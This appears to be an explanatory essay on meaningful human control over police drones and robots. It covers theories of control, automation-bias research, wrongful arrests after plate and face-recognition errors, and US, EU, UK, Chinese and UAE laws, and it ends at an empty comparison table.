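The term "meaningful human control" began as a complaint about British policy on military drones. In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that moving from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and that such a drone could be legal. But ministers assured Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper from the British campaign group Article 36, objected that somebody always sets some limits on an automated weapon's mission, and that this alone is not enough control.

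Article 36 set out what meaningful control requires for each individual attack. The operator needs information about the target area, the reasons the system suggested the target, and the likely effects of an attack. The operator must also take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One approval at the start is not enough if a weapon carries out several attacks that each need separate thought.

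The Australian Army Research Centre also credits Article 36 with the phrase. As it spread, people often left out the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned that "meaningful human control" could then refer to a whole weapon system, to its critical functions or to a single attack. Policing has the same ambiguity. A police chief can control a drone program by deciding what to buy and when to fly it, even if nobody considers whether to stop a particular driver.

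An invented case helps to compare the main accounts of control. A plate reader flags a gray sedan as stolen. A drone follows the sedan to a parking lot and uses its loudspeaker to order the driver out. She gets out with her hands up, so the police have seized her. But she owns the car and got it back last week, and nobody removed its plate from the hot list.

### Direct control and control by design

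*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) examines how the US government understands human control over weapons and self-driving cars. It distinguishes direct control, in which a person can start or stop the machine's action (a "finger on the button" in the case of weapons), from indirect control, in which people test the machine and check its legality beforehand, then trust it to behave as expected.

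The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons relies on both human judgment and design. It requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a weapon that can't finish an engagement as its operator intended must stop or request further input. The Department of Transportation does not assume that a self-driving car needs a human driver, so it relies much more on design. A police drone is like a self-driving car when it follows a vehicle, but more like a weapon when it orders someone out of one, because the order is coercive.

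Direct control might not help the woman in the gray sedan. The operator would see a plate that matches the hot list and a label reading "stolen", and would probably approve the order. Firlej and Taeihagh question whether a human really controls a hypothetical weapon whose operator has very little time to veto an attack. They also found no specific guidance on how an operator should use the power to override.

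Control by design might not help her either. The department could test its cameras and tracking software thoroughly, and both could pass, because the camera read the plate correctly and the drone followed the right car. To catch this error, the department would also have to test the hot list.

The Pentagon can also waive both forms of control, its testing requirements and the operator's button, for an "urgent military operational need", a phrase the directive does not define. A similar exception would be more damaging in policing, where emergencies are routine.

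### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is the most influential philosophical account of meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being "in the loop" is not enough for control, because a person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally, may have too little information, or may not understand what the system can do. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

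Tracking means the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, so its behavior would change if those reasons or facts changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. They illustrate it with software that seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies but was detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures. The software gave correct answers until it was shown a husky in snow.

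For the drone, tracking requires two things to be true:

- If the car were stolen, the drone would order the driver out.
- If the car were not stolen, the drone would leave the driver alone.

The drone in the example fails the second condition. Its software detects whether a plate is on a list, which usually matches whether the car is stolen, just as snow usually appeared with wolves. A high success rate on ordinary days would not reveal the problem.

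The relevant reasons can belong to designers, policymakers or legislators as well as the operator, so a system might satisfy this condition even if nobody approves each action. But people can have conflicting reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a distinction between proximal reasons, such as an intention to brake now, and distal ones, which are broader and further removed from the action. A system can follow proximal reasons but not distal ones. If the operator wants the sedan's driver out of the car, the drone achieves that but defeats the department's wider aim of returning stolen cars to their owners.

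Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be the one at the controls. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this to a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely when they crash but is responsible because they earlier decided to drink. Similarly, a new drone operator may not know that a listing can be weeks out of date, but the manager who let the drone act on unconfirmed listings should have known.

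The tracing condition helps identify who made the important decision, but it seems too easy to satisfy in an arrest. One expert who understands the whole drone program could meet it for thousands of stops without hearing of the woman in the sedan. Police need grounds for suspecting a particular person, so Article 36's insistence on individual decisions fits arrests better. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also acknowledge that a system under meaningful control can pursue bad goals. For example, a police department could have meaningful control over drones it used to harass a neighborhood.

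### Instructions given in advance

Some machines act too fast, or in too large numbers, for a person to consider each action. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests that people could do this thinking beforehand. She takes the idea from medicine, where a patient can sign an advance care directive with instructions for doctors to follow if the patient becomes unable to decide. In her military version, an "advance control directive", commanders would work with a system in training and simulation, slowing down fast operations to examine each decision. They would then write down what the system may do. After an accident, investigators could compare the system's actions with those instructions.

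A police department might instruct its drone to order a driver out only if

- the agency that listed the plate has confirmed within the past hour that the car is still missing,
- the drone has read the plate again since it last lost sight of the car, and
- the car has parked and officers are close enough to take over.

In all other cases the drone would keep following and request instructions from a person. The first instruction would have protected the woman in the sedan, so this arrangement may work better than having an operator approve an order in two seconds.

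The comparison with medicine has an important weakness, because patients write directives about their own bodies, whereas a police department would be writing one about other people's freedom. That is a good reason to have elected officials approve the instructions publicly. The instructions also cover only the situations the department foresaw. It could easily foresee a deaf driver who stays in the car, but it might not think of a driver who stays because she is giving birth.

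### A practical test

Lawyers still disagree about what "meaningful human control" means despite these theories, according to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. But a police department can ask five fairly concrete questions about whoever approves a machine's action.

| Condition | Question | How the operator in the sedan case could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Can the operator see the evidence, its age and what is missing? | The screen shows a match but not the date of the listing |
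| Time | Can the operator check the evidence before the machine acts? | The drone gives the order three seconds after the alert |
| Authority to refuse | Can the operator say no without being overruled or punished? | Supervisors rate operators by the number of cars they stop |
| Competence | Does the operator know the law and how the system fails? | Nobody has explained that listings can be out of date |
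| Record | Can an investigator learn what the operator saw and decided? | The log shows "approved" but not what was on the screen |

An operator needs all of the first four to make a real decision. Unlimited time doesn't help an operator who doesn't have the date of the listing, and the date doesn't help one who has to approve the order anyway. The record makes it possible to hold the operator, or the person who designed the job, responsible afterwards.

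Time is the easiest condition to calculate. Suppose one operator supervises four drones, and each needs 30 seconds of attention every two minutes. Together they take up all 120 seconds (4 × 30), so the operator has no time left to call the agency that listed the plate. Even this schedule works only if the drones take turns. If they need attention at random moments, then while one drone needs the operator, the chance that at least one of the other three does too is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. With only two drones in total, the chance is 25%.

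Errors also accumulate across steps. If each of the six steps in the arrest chain is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all six are right in about 89% of cases (0.98⁶), so roughly one arrest in nine would contain a mistake. A reviewer who caught half of these faulty arrests would miss the mistake in about one in 18. In practice the errors are often not independent. If the hot list is wrong, an accurate camera and a reliable tracker will lead the police to the wrong driver.

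The Policing Project, a research center at New York University's law school, has proposed rules for human control of police robots. People would decide where a robot goes and how it interacts with the public, and the system would automatically record their commands. A person would have to approve any patrol area suggested by an algorithm, though the robot could still steer around obstacles by itself. Only human operators could hold two-way conversations, and they would have to identify themselves and their agency at the start.

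Under these rules, a drone could not order the driver out on its own. The conversation rule's exception for announcements would not apply, because it covers general announcements in an emergency and this is a command to one person. The woman would also learn that a human was speaking and which agency had stopped her.

The proposal is clearer about who must decide than about whether that person can decide well. It calls for a "reasonable degree of control" but leaves courts and policymakers to define the term. It sets no limit on the number of robots per operator, so an overloaded operator could approve everything and still comply. Isaacs and colleagues suggest that robots may not be suited to making stops at all, or only under a human officer's supervision, partly because people may not trust a robot to treat them fairly.

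### Experiments on reviewers

Even a reviewer with enough time may accept a machine's output without checking it properly, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes the two kinds of mistake that result: acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems that the machine did not flag.

*Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) describes three experiments in which people judged whether two faces showed the same person. An on-screen label already gave an answer, which was usually right. In all three experiments, people judged the faces less accurately when the label was wrong.

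Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested a situation closer to a police investigation. They showed 149 members of the public a picture of a robber and three possible matches, all of whom were presumably innocent. Each match came with a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84, which the researchers had assigned at random. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated the highest-scored face's similarity to the robber at 4.21 on average, compared with 3.58 for the middle-scored face and 3.20 for the lowest.

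But the scores did not affect whom they accused. The 110 participants who picked someone split about evenly among the three scores. A criminal record had a much larger effect. In a second task, again with random labels, 51.2% of those who picked someone chose the man with a history of similar crimes, and 22.6% chose a man who had served in the Coast Guard. So the study is better evidence against showing reviewers a suspect's record than against showing them a confidence score. The participants were untrained, and most failed an attention check.

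Search results can mislead professionals too. Stewart and Kukucka describe an earlier study in which researchers shuffled the results of a fingerprint search before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

Reviewers can make the opposite mistake too, by overruling a machine that is right. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave Londoners 160 pairs of faces, of which only 10% showed two different people. Participants judged each pair twice, first alone and then with a face recognition system's answer. The system was right about every pair, and the researchers told participants that its accuracy on similar tests was over 99.9%. No participant matched its perfect score, although they could have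 by copying its answers.

*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports the same pattern in earlier work with a system that did make errors. People using the system did worse than the system alone because they overturned correct results and missed real errors. Those who trusted automation more gained more from the system's help. This is expected with a very accurate system, but such trust would be harmful with a plate reader like Roseville's, because most of its alerts for stolen or felony vehicles were wrong.

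Rare errors are especially hard to catch. Mueller and colleagues cite a study in which people comparing pairs of faces missed about a quarter of the mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, but nearly half of the mismatches when only one pair in ten was mismatched. This is a problem for police because reviewers get less practice at noticing a system's mistakes as it becomes more accurate.

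Effort and incentives also affect whether reviewers catch errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. Participants with a favorable view of AI also corrected fewer errors.

The evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four had tested experts on tasks that fitted their own work, while many of the nine had used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. A detective who will have to defend an arrest in court has a better reason to be careful, but knowing the job does not guarantee accuracy. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which passport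 officers matched faces no better than untrained people, although German officers did better in another study.

### Ben Green's critique

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Green and Chen (2019) asked people to make predictions about defendants awaiting trial, using case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. Even participants who saw the score predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they judged its accuracy poorly. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, concludes from evidence like this that human oversight often gives false reassurance.

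In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms while leaving the operator to take the blame. He proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, present evidence that its planned oversight works, and give the public a say.

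A defender of human oversight could fairly object that most of these experiments ask people to do what software does best, such as comparing two faces. An officer can also ask for identification, call the agency that listed a plate or listen to an alibi. But a department can't assume that officers will do those things, so the objection supports Green's demand for evidence.

### Errors that got past people

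In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and young daughters for stealing watches from a shop, a theft he had not committed. A face recognition search using a poor still from the shop's security video had returned his old driver's license photograph as a possible match. A detective put the photograph in a lineup for a security contractor, who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. She picked Williams, and a magistrate approved a warrant for his arrest. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

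At least three people could have stopped this arrest, but none of them had good independent evidence. The contractor compared Williams with the same video the software had used, so the resemblance that produced the false match could mislead her too. Her choice then looked like eyewitness evidence to the magistrate. In 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and to stop making arrests based only on a face recognition result, or on a lineup that follows directly from one.

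When police have stopped the wrong car after a plate alert, they have usually skipped a simple check. In Aurora, Colorado, in August 2020, police drew their guns on Brittney Gilliam and four girls aged 6 to 17 and made them lie face down in a parking lot. Gilliam was driving an SUV, but the stolen vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana with the same plate number. An officer who compared the type of vehicle or the state on the plate would have seen the mistake. Aurora settled for $1.9 million in 2024. San Francisco had earlier paid $495,000 to Denise Green after officers looking for a gray truck stopped her Lexus.

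In Baltimore County, Maryland, by contrast, the reviewers were right. On October 20, 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice and put the empty bag in his pocket. Omnilert's software, which looks for weapons in the school's camera images, flagged the bag as a possible gun. Several police officers arrived and pointed their guns at him, he told The Banner. They handcuffed him, searched him and found the bag.

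The alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the county police department, according to an inspector general's report covered by The Banner. It arrived at 7:04 p.m., and school safety staff began reviewing it within about a minute. Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* reports that the staff quickly determined there was no weapon. The principal, who did not see that the safety team had canceled the alert, told the school's police officer, who called for help, according to *False AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag Prompts Review of School Surveillance*, a summary of the school system's account by the aggregator Particle.news.

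The reviewers caught the error, but their decision never reached the people who acted on the alert. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun* (2025) also attributes the failure to miscommunication among administrators. The school system said staff needed retraining. That may help, but a more reliable remedy would be to send every cancellation to everyone who received the alert and require the principal to check for one before calling the police. The officers who arrived also had a chance to reconsider, but by then they were responding to a school's report of a possible gun, not to a doubtful camera image.

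Allen's family and others suspected racial bias, because he is Black. The state's Inspector General for Education rejected that explanation, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The company blamed the lighting on the bag, among other problems with the image. The inspector general also found that the software had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023 and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. That suggests the reviewers were usually good at dismissing false alarms. But with that many alerts, even a rare breakdown in communication will eventually send armed officers to a child.

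### Better-designed review

Supporters of human oversight can reply that these failures came from badly designed review, and there is some evidence for this. *Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that people rely less on a machine's wrong advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations of the advice are less dependable, because they can make people trust it too much and seem to help mainly when checking the advice is easier than doing the task alone.

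Plate alerts are well suited to this kind of check. The operator could type in the plate from the photograph before seeing the software's reading, and the process would stop if the two differed. Roseville's manual plate checks are similar and seem to have worked, probably because almost anyone can compare a photograph with seven characters of text.

Face matches need more safeguards because comparing faces is difficult. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding the software's scores and the suspects' criminal records, shuffling the order of the candidates, and having a second examiner repeat the comparison without knowing the first one's answer. They did not test these safeguards, so how much they would help is uncertain. Showing the score might sometimes be useful. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, people who saw only "match" or "mismatch" were no less accurate than those who saw a similarity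 score, but they leaned toward "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs.

Stewart and Kukucka also propose adding the faces of people who could not have committed the crime, for example because they were already dead. An examiner who picks one of them has clearly made a mistake. Departments could also mix fake alerts in with other kinds of alerts and count how many of the fakes reviewers reject. Airport X-ray software already tests screeners this way by occasionally inserting a picture of a weapon into the image of a bag. Reviewers would see errors more often, and the public would get a measured catch rate, the kind of evidence Green wants.

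All of these improvements take time, and speed is a large part of why drones appeal to the police. An operator with four drones can't type in plates, call other agencies and wait for a second opinion. But the woman in the gray sedan has already parked, and the drone can watch the car, and follow her if she drives off, while somebody calls to ask whether the car is still missing.

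## Which laws require a human decision

A police department that wants quick results can skip careful review unless the law requires it. Some laws ban armed machines, whoever controls them. Others require a human operator, or require a person to check a machine's match before police act on it. The weakest only require police to disclose what technology they use. One of these protections can't replace another, since a state that bans armed drones may still let software choose whom an unarmed drone follows.

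### The Massachusetts bill

The strictest American proposal is Massachusetts House bill H.5444, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026). It covers any device that moves or flies and "operates at a distance from its operator or supervisor", whether it follows commands or reacts to its own sensors. The same rules therefore apply to a remote-controlled bomb robot and a drone that flies itself.

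The bill would make it a crime to make, sell, possess or operate such a device with a weapon on it. It defines a weapon as anything designed to threaten or cause death, incapacitation or physical injury, which includes Tasers and pepper gel as well as guns. A first offense would carry at least 18 months' imprisonment.

A separate clause prohibits using a robot to physically restrain a person, or attempting to. It applies to anyone, "whether or not acting under color of law" (using official power), and so includes police. A first offense carries up to two and a half years in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both.

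The restraint clause makes no exception for human control. An operator who steers a robot to hold a suspect commits the same offense as one who lets the robot decide whom to hold. This is true even if the operator has plenty of time, a clear picture and strong grounds for an arrest. An officer would therefore have to hold the suspect in person.

The bill's exceptions for police cover only weapons, not restraint. Police may use an armed robot to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, for example by blowing open a door to reach a hostage. Ron Mariano's *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026) mentions the exemptions for law enforcement but not that they exclude restraint.

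A third exception, for training, appears to contain a drafting error. It allows training for the uses in "clauses (ii) and (iii)", but clause (iii) is the training exception itself. Read literally, it leaves out training for bomb disposal, surely the least controversial use of an armed robot.

The table applies the bill to machines and cases from earlier sections.

| Use of a machine | Likely result under H.5444 |
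| --- | --- |
| A drone follows a car | Allowed |
| A drone orders a driver out through its loudspeaker | Probably allowed, since an order is not physical restraint |
| A drone pulls a knife from a man's hand with a magnet (Sacramento) | Probably allowed, since the magnet is not designed to hurt anyone |
| A robot fires tear gas into a motel room (Lubbock) | Banned as use of a weapon |
| A robot pins a man to the ground (Lubbock) | Banned as restraint |
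| A robot carries a bomb to a gunman (Dallas) | Banned as use of a weapon |
| A driverless patrol car blocks a suspect's way | Unclear, because the bill does not define physical restraint |
| Police remotely lock a suspect inside a self-driving car | Probably banned as restraint |
| A school drone sprays a gunman with pepper gel | Banned as use of a weapon |
| A school drone rams a gunman | Unclear, because the drone may be a weapon without having one mounted on it |

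A New York City bill would have banned the city's police from using armed robots, and from using any robot in a way substantially likely to cause death, according to Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021). The second ban would have covered ramming by an unarmed vehicle if it was likely enough to kill. The bill does not seem to have passed.

The ban on restraint is easy to defend for routine arrests, because an operator can't feel how hard a machine is pressing on someone's chest. It is harder to defend in a case like Lubbock, where the man had already fired at officers. If the robot had not pinned him, they would have had to approach him themselves or shoot him again. A narrower law could allow an operator at the scene to use a robot to hold an armed person briefly, until officers reach him. Legislators may reasonably prefer a flat ban because it is easier to enforce,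 but it could sometimes lead to more violence.

The bill also exempts the Department of Defense and the state's National Guard completely. It does not exempt federal agents such as immigration officers, but it may not bind them either. In August 2026, California legislators were trying to stop federal immigration agents from using gloves that deliver electric shocks. The law professor Vikram Amar said that states can't regulate how federal officers do their jobs, according to KPBS's *California Democrats race to ban electric shock gloves before ICE buys them* (2026). If he is right, a federal agency could use a robot to hold someone in Boston regardless of Massachusetts law.

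### Why the bill stalled

The Massachusetts House passed H.5444 by 155 votes to 1 on May 20, 2026, and the bill went to the Senate's budget committee the next day. Boston Dynamics, which makes robot dogs, and two industry groups testified for the Senate's version in 2025, according to the law firm Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*. Robot makers have a commercial reason to want such a law, since people may not want robots in shops and warehouses if they associate them with guns.

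The regular formal session ended on July 31 without a Senate vote on H.5444. New rules let legislators keep meeting after that date, but only to vote on bills already in a conference committee, which reconciles the House and Senate versions of a bill (NEPM's *Massachusetts lawmakers pivot to campaign trail mode as regularly scheduled sessions end* (2026)). H.5444 could not be in a conference committee because the Senate had not passed a version of it. On September 2, the record in LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) still showed no Senate action.

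The two remaining options were for the Senate to pass the bill in an informal session, where a single objection can block it, or for negotiators to add its text to a larger bill. Mintz had suggested the economic development bill, which did reach a conference committee. Lisinski (2026) reported in *Frustrated by 'prolonged inaction,' Spilka might backtrack on extending legislative deadline* that in November legislators still had dozens of major decisions to make in the eight weeks left of their term. The ban does not seem to have become law by December.

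### The veto in California

California came closer to enacting a ban. In 2024 both chambers of its legislature unanimously passed Akilah Weber's bill AB 2681, which would have banned making, selling or operating armed robots. The penalty would have been a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, far milder than the prison sentence proposed in Massachusetts. The bill did not mention using robots to restrain people.

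Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In his veto statement, quoted in Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024), he supported sensible limits on drones but wrote that police "sometimes use remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force" to drive armed suspects into the open or to protect officers. Police in Lubbock used a robot in almost exactly this way the same month.

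California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Weapons* (2024) lists two exceptions for police in the version of the bill that legislators considered in June, although Police Magazine reports that the bill had none. Much like those in Massachusetts, the exceptions are for explosives and for destroying property during a deadly threat. Neither covers Newsom's example, since tear gas is a weapon under the bill and the police would be using it on a person. The committee also pointed out that the bill would have prohibited what police did in Dallas.

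Newsom objected to losing remote-controlled robots, not to keeping a person in charge of them. A bill that allowed less-lethal force only when a human operator approved each use would have met his objection. EFF would reject that compromise because it wants to bar police drones and robots from causing any bodily harm, including with Tasers and pepper spray. The two sides disagree about what police would do without the robot. Tear gas from a robot may keep a suspect from being shot if officers would otherwise storm the room, but it adds force if they would otherwise wait outside.

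Weber, by then a state senator called Weber Pierson, tried again in 2025 with SB 93, which failed in February 2026. This version exempted every federal, state and local employee acting within the scope of their job, so it could not have restricted police (California Legislature's *Weapons* (2025)). It explicitly distinguished autonomous from human-controlled machines only in an exception for "nonautonomous" robots in robot-fighting competitions.

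### New York's two bills

New York's legislators are considering a ban on arming robots or using them to restrain people. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) (S3133) has the same text as the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) (A399). The bills apply to police and have the usual exceptions for explosives and property. Violators would pay a civil penalty of $25,000 to $100,000 but would not go to prison. Neither bill seems to have passed.

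The New York and Massachusetts bills both require police to get a warrant before sending a robot onto private property or tracking someone with it, if an officer would need a warrant to do the same. In Massachusetts, this applies only to robots that carry weapons or bomb-disposal equipment. In New York, it applies to any "robotic device", which the bills define as a machine that moves on the ground. They use a separate term for aircraft, and the warrant clause doesn't include that term. So neither state's clause would cover an ordinary police drone with a camera, which is the machine police would be most likely to use to follow someone home. The Fourth Amendment would still apply, but people might have to go through a long court case to settle how, which such a clause is meant to prevent.

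An Ohio law enacted in 2026 requires police to get a warrant for a drone search if they would need one to search in person, with several exceptions, according to Police1's *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* (2026). When the law requires a warrant, a judge has to consider the search before the drone takes off. But following a suspect along public streets generally doesn't require a warrant, so the law probably doesn't affect most drone pursuits.

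### States with laws on armed police drones

Several states already restrict armed police drones. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, EFF, 2026) is therefore too sweeping when it says many Americans are realizing there are "no laws protecting them" from armed police drones and robots.

The best-known law, passed by North Dakota in 2015, forbids police to authorize drones armed with lethal weapons. The sponsor had wanted to ban all weapons, but legislators narrowed the bill after police lobbied against it. State law therefore allows a drone to carry a Taser or pepper spray, and the ban does not require a person to fire the weapon. Federal aviation rules may still prohibit such weapons.

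Other states went further and banned weaponized police drones. Virginia did so in 2015, with an exception for facilities at Wallops Island, and Minnesota did so in 2020. Illinois followed in 2023 with a ban that expressly includes less-lethal weapons.

All these laws concern drones. Minneapolis police may not put a pepper-spray nozzle on a quadcopter, but the drone law doesn't stop them from attaching explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, as Dallas police did. EFF notes a different gap in San Francisco's policy, which bans only deadly force by robots.

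Where no law applies, the decision may depend on the manufacturer. EFF is worried by June 2026 comments from Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio. He said it had been wrong to suggest that the company would stop the military from arming its drones, and called it "misguided" for people in Silicon Valley to write such bans. He was answering a question about the military, so his comments don't show that Skydio wants police to arm its drones, but they illustrate how easily a company can change a policy that no law requires.

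The Policing Project argues that supporters of armed robots should want rules too. If an unregulated robot injures a bystander, the public may turn against all police robots, including those that search for missing people.

### Laws that require a human operator

Legislators could also allow a machine to use force or hold someone only if a person controls it. American states have largely ignored this option. The bans in Massachusetts and New York apply even when a person is in control, and North Dakota's law permits less-lethal weapons without requiring human control.

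The clearest requirement for a person is still in ordinary arrest law, which in California and in England and Wales gives the power of arrest only to people. But it doesn't cover every step, so an officer could make a lawful arrest after software had chosen the suspect, launched the drone and followed the suspect's car across a city.

Aviation rules require a remote pilot, but not one who knows why the police want the person below.

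### When a match is not enough

More states have regulated the use of software to identify suspects. Under a 2020 Washington law, police can't use a face recognition result as the sole basis for probable cause, though they may combine it with other evidence. Maine, Alabama and Colorado have adopted similar rules. Maryland's 2024 law requires additional, independently obtained evidence.

Without the word "independently," the rule might have allowed Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit. Police could have counted the security contractor's choice from the lineup as a second piece of evidence, even though it was based on the same video as the false match. Detroit's settlement bars police from doing this.

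Virginia bars police from using a facial recognition match in an affidavit to establish probable cause for a warrant, although a defendant may use one to show innocence. This stops a magistrate from giving the match too much weight. It could also hide the software's role, because police can use a match to find a suspect, collect other evidence and never tell the magistrate where the investigation began. The magistrate would then have no way to know whether the match influenced the other evidence.

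Washington's law also requires "meaningful human review" when a public agency uses face recognition for decisions with legal effects. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision. These requirements cover competence and authority, two of the five conditions in the practical test for operators. The definition does not specify how much time the reviewer must have or what the screen must show, so an agency might comply by giving a trained reviewer three seconds per match.

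Fewer laws require a human decision before police act on a plate reader alert, even though an alert can lead to a stop within minutes. Under a rule Virginia adopted in 2025, an alert alone is not reasonable suspicion, so before stopping a car the officer must either have independent grounds or confirm that the plate or vehicle matches the database entry.

An officer who followed that rule would have noticed that Denise Green's Lexus was not a gray truck. The rule would not have helped the woman in the gray sedan, whose plate really was on the hot list. To protect her, the law would also have to require the officer to call the agency that listed the plate.

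### Automated decisions in the European Union

Article 11 of the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. An arrest plainly has such an effect. But a member state may authorize such decisions by law if it provides safeguards, which must include the right to have a human intervene.

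The right to human intervention helps someone on a watchlist more than someone a machine is already holding, because a person who intervenes an hour later can release the prisoner but can't undo the arrest.

The reach of Article 11 also depends on how courts interpret the word "solely". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the general data protection law if the lender who makes the final choice draws strongly on the score. If courts read Article 11 the same way, an officer clicking "approve" on every alert would not be enough to make the decisions human. This would come close to requiring meaningful human control, but the case was about loans, and a court might allow police to rely more on automation.

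Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act of 2024 has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except to look for certain victims, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or independent authority must authorize each use, although in an emergency police can start first and apply for authorization within 24 hours. Even when the use is allowed, police may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output.

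Article 14 of the EU AI Act most closely reflects the research on reviewers. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the systems. At least two competent people must separately verify a match from a high-risk system that identifies people remotely before anyone acts on it. Police are exempt from this two-person rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

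These duties have not started. Developers were to comply from August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for such systems to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For AI built into regulated products, the duties start on August 2, 2028.

The AI Act also has gaps that matter for automated arrests. A license plate is not biometric data, so the two-person rule doesn't cover plate readers. Neither article mentions drones that follow cars or bans weapons on police robots.

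### The United Kingdom's change of direction

The United Kingdom used to have a rule much like Article 11, under which police could not take a significant decision solely by automated means unless a law required or authorized it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 reversed that default, so police may now take many such decisions if they tell the person, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so a token click should not exempt police from these duties.

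The police can skip the safeguards if following them would, for instance, harm a criminal investigation. A person must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. This makes sense for something like a fraud alert, where telling the suspect might ruin the case, but for a stop in the street the reconsideration would come too late.

The old restriction remains for sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies someone. Decisions based on a face match are therefore more tightly restricted than those based on a plate match. Software could lawfully decide to send a drone after a car because of its plate, as long as the police followed the safeguards, but a constable would still have to make the arrest.

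### China and the United Arab Emirates

Chinese law requires human checks before some penalties and arrests. The Administrative Penalties Law, revised in 2021, requires officials to review recordings from automated monitoring equipment before using them as evidence for a penalty. This rule applies to traffic cameras and perhaps to the robot that identifies traffic violations. Police can make a formal criminal arrest only after a prosecutor's office approves it or a court orders it. But in urgent cases they can detain a suspect first, and a prosecutor's office may approve an arrest without anyone there questioning the software.

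China's Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, lets people refuse fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. This right suits online loan applications better than arrests, because people can't refuse to be arrested.

The United Arab Emirates' 2021 data protection law gives people a similar right to object to automated decisions. The law exempts government authorities that handle personal data, as well as data held by security and judicial bodies, so people can't use this right against the Dubai police. The country's criminal procedure law gives designated officers the power to order an arrest, so even there, the lack of a required human decision mainly affects the steps before the arrest.

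### Disclosure and local approval

The lightest rules let police use a machine as long as the public can find out about it. New York City's POST Act, passed in 2020, requires police to publish policies on their surveillance technology but doesn't let the city council veto individual devices. Massachusetts's bill would add quarterly reports on each use of a robot with a weapon or bomb-disposal equipment, including the target and purpose. It would not require reports on unarmed drones.

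California's law on military equipment, under which San Francisco debated lethal robots, covers unarmed drones and ground robots as well as weaponized vehicles. The public must have a chance to comment before elected officials decide whether to allow this equipment. Oakland police dropped a plan for robots armed with shotguns after a public outcry, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety.

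A procedural law kept lethal robots out of two cities, while the governor's veto stopped a statewide ban. The law's weakness is that each city decides for itself and can reverse its decision. A council also approves a type of machine in advance, so its vote can't replace a decision about the particular person the machine will stop.

### The rules compared

The laws and bills on weapons mostly don't regulate the choice of suspect, nor do those on matches and automated decisions mostly regulate the use of force. The table lists the main ones by the step of the arrest chain they affect. Not every provision necessarily took effect in the year of enactment.

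| Jurisdiction | Step | Rule | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
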